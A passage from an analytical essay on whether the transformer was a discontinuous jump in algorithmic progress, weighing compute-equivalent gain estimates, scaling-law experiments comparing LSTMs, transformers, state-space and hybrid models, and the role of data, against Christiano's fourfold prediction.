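A fifth of nine years' progress equals 1.8 years at the average rate. The NeurIPS version raises the gain to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and the share to 23%. Its summary still gives the preprint's range of 3 to 46. Both central estimates are above Christiano's fourfold threshold, but the preprint's interval extends below it. The team did not control for the length of text that each model could use, so the estimates may be too low if transformers do better on long texts.

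*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger figure, citing Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the transformer. Ho and colleagues did not make that estimate themselves in either version of their paper. It probably comes from a result they quote from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers three years of progress, including the addition of attention to recurrent networks, so not all of the gain came from the transformer.

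#### Was the trend smooth?

The eight-month halving time does not show that progress was steady, because Ho and colleagues assumed a constant exponential rate, and fitting such a curve to a series of sudden jumps would also produce a steady average. When they tested whether the rate changed after particular years, they found markedly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually slight when they put the break in other years between 2016 and 2020. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. Their estimate of progress among non-transformers alone, which would have helped to show whether the older designs were stalling, was too noisy to use.

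Estimates of algorithmic progress may also be biased because they rely on models that laboratories chose to train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the choice of compute may depend on the quality of the algorithm, which the data record only in part. If laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the analysis attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If groups with little compute have the better methods, it overestimates progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite the note as a reason to think that the estimated total gain may be about ten times too high, but the bias can go in either direction. With a tenfold correction, the total gain would be 2,200, and the transformer's share would rise only from 20% to 26% if its own gain remained 7.2-fold.

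The same bias could affect the 7.2 figure, since the laboratories that adopted transformers also trained much larger models than most others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two. If half of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from better data, the transformer's share of the remainder would double to about 40%, and it would look much more like a rare large step among many small ones.

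### Reasoning models and the fourfold prediction

Reasoning models offer a way to check Christiano's fourfold prediction. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024, three years after he made the prediction. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Anson Ho and Berg estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

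Ten is well above four, but reasoning models also cost substantially more to run because they produce much more text for each answer. Part of the benefit therefore comes from spending more on compute. That defence is incomplete because Christiano specified in 2021 that he meant training compute. He could also deny that reasoning was a single innovation, since it came from large laboratories and followed years of work on reinforcement learning and on getting models to write out their steps. But the transformer also combined parts from earlier work, and Christiano still counted it as a win that exceeded his threshold.

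On balance, the estimate counts against Christiano's prediction that later gains would be smaller, since it is about as large as Ho and colleagues' figure for the transformer. But the two estimates use different methods and tests, so they cannot show whether one gain was larger than the other.

At an eight-month halving time, a tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take only seven to ten months and look routine. But the estimate includes improvements after pretraining and covers the period when reasoning models arrived. The trend therefore already includes the jump, which makes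 it a poor baseline for judging the jump's size.

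## Experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs and newer architectures

Different groups trained their systems in different ways, so published results mix the effects of architecture, data and budget. Experimenters can separate these effects by training an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and plotting each model's loss against compute. The plot also shows whether the transformer's gain changes with scale, which a single number such as Ho and colleagues' 7.2 cannot show.

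### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose each design's loss follows a power law in compute, C, where loss means the part above the floor that no amount of compute can remove.

old design: L = a·C^(−α)

new design: L = b·C^(−β)

To find the gain, let the old design use compute C and ask how much compute, C′, the new one needs to reach the same loss:

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

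gain = C ÷ C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the innovation is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute for as long as the power laws hold. For example, let a = b = 4, α = 0.06 and β = 0.08, with compute in arbitrary units:

| Old design's compute | Loss | New design's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
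| 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.32 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Below one unit of compute, the new design does worse than the old one, so a small experiment could miss its advantage. The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The new design needs a tenth of the compute to match an old model trained with 10,000 units, but the old design needs about 22 times the compute to match a new model trained with 10,000. If the two designs perform equally well when the new one first appears, its steeper exponent produces no immediate jump and only changes how quickly performance improves as compute budgets grow.

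### Early scaling studies

In a 2025 online debate about whether AI progress is continuous, one participant offered the transformer as a counterexample, saying that language models had no continuous scaling laws before it. Another cited *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained LSTMs on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus. With the best model size for each amount of data, loss fell smoothly as a power law with an exponent of about 0.066, so doubling the data cut loss by about 4.4%.

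LSTMs also improved predictably, which disproves the claim that only transformers did. It doesn't show that LSTMs improved as fast as transformers. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the loss curve without making it steeper, but the language models they compared were all recurrent, and they measured loss against data, not compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers and LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens. With the same number of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones. One would expect this because an LSTM's state has a fixed size, and it means that tests on short passages can hide much of the difference.

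Droppo and Elibol (2021), at Amazon, made the first comparison of compute exponents in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict upcoming sound in 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. The compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, as in the example above, and both designs approached the same minimum loss.

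### A controlled comparison on text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. They also built a "retro" transformer with an early activation function, normalisation method, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule instead of modern ones. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, then fitted a power law to the best results of each design. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

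The gain therefore depends heavily on the loss or compute budget at which one measures it. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a perplexity of about 200) and 29 times less to reach 2.5 (a perplexity of about 81). Extending the curves to typical 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times.

For 2023 they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and divided the total gain over the LSTM into parts:

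| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The balance changed because Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on larger models, whereas DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that data should grow just as fast as model size. Mixture of experts, which activates only part of a network for each token, contributes a factor of two, an estimate taken from other studies. Measured in logarithms, the move to the early transformer makes up 72% of the total, and 88% when combined with the rebalancing. An earlier version, summarised online by the group's laboratory, MIT FutureTech, put the combined share at 91% for a larger 2025 budget, so the revision did not change the main conclusion.

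By comparison, changes to the transformer after 2017 did little at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested four changes one at a time and found gains that multiply to 3.55, but when they reverted all four at once, the combined gain was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. If such interactions are common, combining the separately measured gains from many small improvements overstates their total effect.

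#### Progress depends on the reference point

Scale dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress ambiguous, because the rate depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with about four times more compute each time but no new algorithms. The model's algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

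This complicates Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Part of that steady trend may come from the transformer's advantage growing as compute budgets grew. If so, using the trend to convert the transformer's gain into years of progress would understate the jump, because the trend already includes some of the transformer's benefit. OpenAI's estimate for image recognition, a halving every 16 months, avoids this problem because it covers a period before transformers mattered in that field. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals more than eight years of progress.

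#### How far to trust the numbers

The 2023 figures depend on extending curves from tiny models across roughly five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so their combined share is more reliable than the total.

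Their large-scale figures also hold the transformer's compute fixed, which gives a larger gain than fixing the LSTM's. Before the correction for Kaplan's advice, the early transformer's gain is about 1,300 when the transformer has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the same curves imply only about 220 when the LSTM has that budget.

The LSTM had a single layer. A second layer made it worse at every size the group tested, but that may not hold for models thousands of times larger. For each size, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and took most other settings from a 2017 study. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent, and point out that the field needed years to learn how to scale transformers. The LSTM's training signal also passed through only 32 tokens at a time, which probably made long-range patterns harder to learn. However, the passages were only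 128 tokens long, so the transformer could make little use of its advantage on long texts.

The choice of LSTM matters even more than the tuning in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM without attention, a design that would have been available in 2012, whereas Christiano was comparing the transformer with an LSTM that already had attention. Some of the 77-fold gain therefore comes from work done between 2014 and 2016, but the experiment cannot show how much.

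Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier proposed that the transformer's gain depends on scale, and estimated the gain at 20 to 50 times. They reasoned that attention carries a large overhead in small models but makes better use of parallel hardware in big ones, and cited the speech results. They did not train an LSTM but took their numbers from the 2017 translation results. Both ends of their range compare one transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks. (They describe the lower comparison as English to French, but the compute figure belongs to the English-to-German ensemble.) The ensemble's extra copies inflate both figures, so the apparent agreement between 20 to 50 and Gundlach and colleagues' 77 is weak support for either estimate.

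### Whether other designs match the transformer

Several newer designs bring back the LSTM's running state but still train in parallel. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, do this by making each update linear in the previous state h:

h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

Here x is the input, A sets how much of the old state to keep, and B sets how much of the input to add. Two consecutive updates of this form combine into one update of the same form. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens instead of 1,024 steps. An ordinary LSTM passes its old state through nonlinear functions, so its updates cannot be combined this way.

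In the largest scaling study, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a descendant of the LSTM called the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute across almost the whole range tested. The study covered 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM, whose updates are linear, needs less compute to process a sequence, which leaves more for a larger model. The team includes the xLSTM's developers, among them Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the original LSTM. Their transformer used the full attention of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model, so a transformer with a less compute-intensive form of attention might have done better, especially on long texts.

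Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple came closer to the original LSTM in *ParaRNN*. They kept the nonlinear updates and treated all the states in a passage as unknowns in one system of equations. Their program guesses every state at once and then corrects the guesses in parallel, and three rounds of correction were enough. At about 7 billion parameters, their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. It still did worse than the transformer on some reasoning benchmarks. This is about as close as anyone has come to the comparison Christiano wanted, which required an LSTM that engineers had spent the same years improving as the transformer.

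Other results favour the transformer. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) compared designs at three sizes between 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A modern transformer improved faster with compute than two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV-7, and RWKV-7 improved slowest. These rates are uncertain because each design was tested at only three sizes. But in *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite ranking at 1.5 billion parameters. The best version of their new model beat a transformer by an average of 2.2 percentage points across standard benchmarks. The ranking seems to depend on the version of each design and on who tunes it.

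#### Recall and hybrid models

Recurrent models remain weaker than transformers at copying text and looking up details from earlier in a passage, because their memory has a fixed size. In one 7-billion-parameter configuration, an attention layer stores 128 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores about one. Transformers, however, struggle to track a state that changes step by step. In Danieli and colleagues' tests of single layers, attention did barely better than chance at deciding whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, while their LSTM did this perfectly.

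Developers increasingly combine attention with recurrence. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. On a test of long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 against the transformer's 70.9, although part of that difference came from a new way of extending the model to longer inputs. The two models differed slightly in size and training settings, but this is one of the cleanest comparisons at a realistic scale.

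The savings amount to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5-fold and twofold. Both are well below the fourfold gain that Christiano said would surprise him, so the hybrid fits his expectation that later architectural gains would be smaller. The hybrid also keeps a quarter of the attention layers, combining them with recurrence instead of replacing attention entirely.

#### What a later match says about 2017

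These results show that designs other than the transformer can make good use of large budgets. They also suggest that much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM came from training in parallel, since recurrent networks became competitive once researchers found ways to train them in parallel too. They do not show that a rival was ready in 2017, because Apple's LSTM relies on later work. It uses a modern transformer's framework with attention removed, other parts from Mamba, custom software for recent chips, and training rules that researchers worked out on transformers.

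In the 1980s, computer scientists described the method of merging steps in pairs, and by 2017 other researchers were already simplifying recurrent networks to make them faster. A parallel recurrent model was therefore a plausible next step, but its later success is weak evidence of how long it would have taken to develop without the transformer as a guide.

### Scale and data compared with architecture

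Some researchers think the argument over architectures misses the main cause of progress. An influential source for this view is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that can use ever more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His argument leaves room for architecture, because he recommends looking for designs that make better use of extra compute.

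A more recent version of this view attributes progress to data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this in general terms, though it also notes that large laboratories had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

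They started with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was already a transformer. The experiment therefore compares the effect of data with that of later refinements to the transformer, and its results match Gundlach and colleagues' finding that those refinements brought modest savings at small scale. It does not measure how much the transformer itself contributed.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main benefit was to make larger budgets usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that small experiments mostly miss this. They add that the effect of a better dataset may also depend on scale, because careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They did not test this at larger budgets.

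The experiments with LSTMs give the strongest reason to think that architecture affects the return on compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget Patel and Han used, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that the early transformer had a roughly 100-fold gain over a plain LSTM. That is several times the gain from six years of better data, though the two figures come from different tests and the first is extrapolated from smaller models. If the difference in scaling exponents is real, a laboratory that kept using the plain LSTM would have fallen further behind with each increase in compute, even with the same data.
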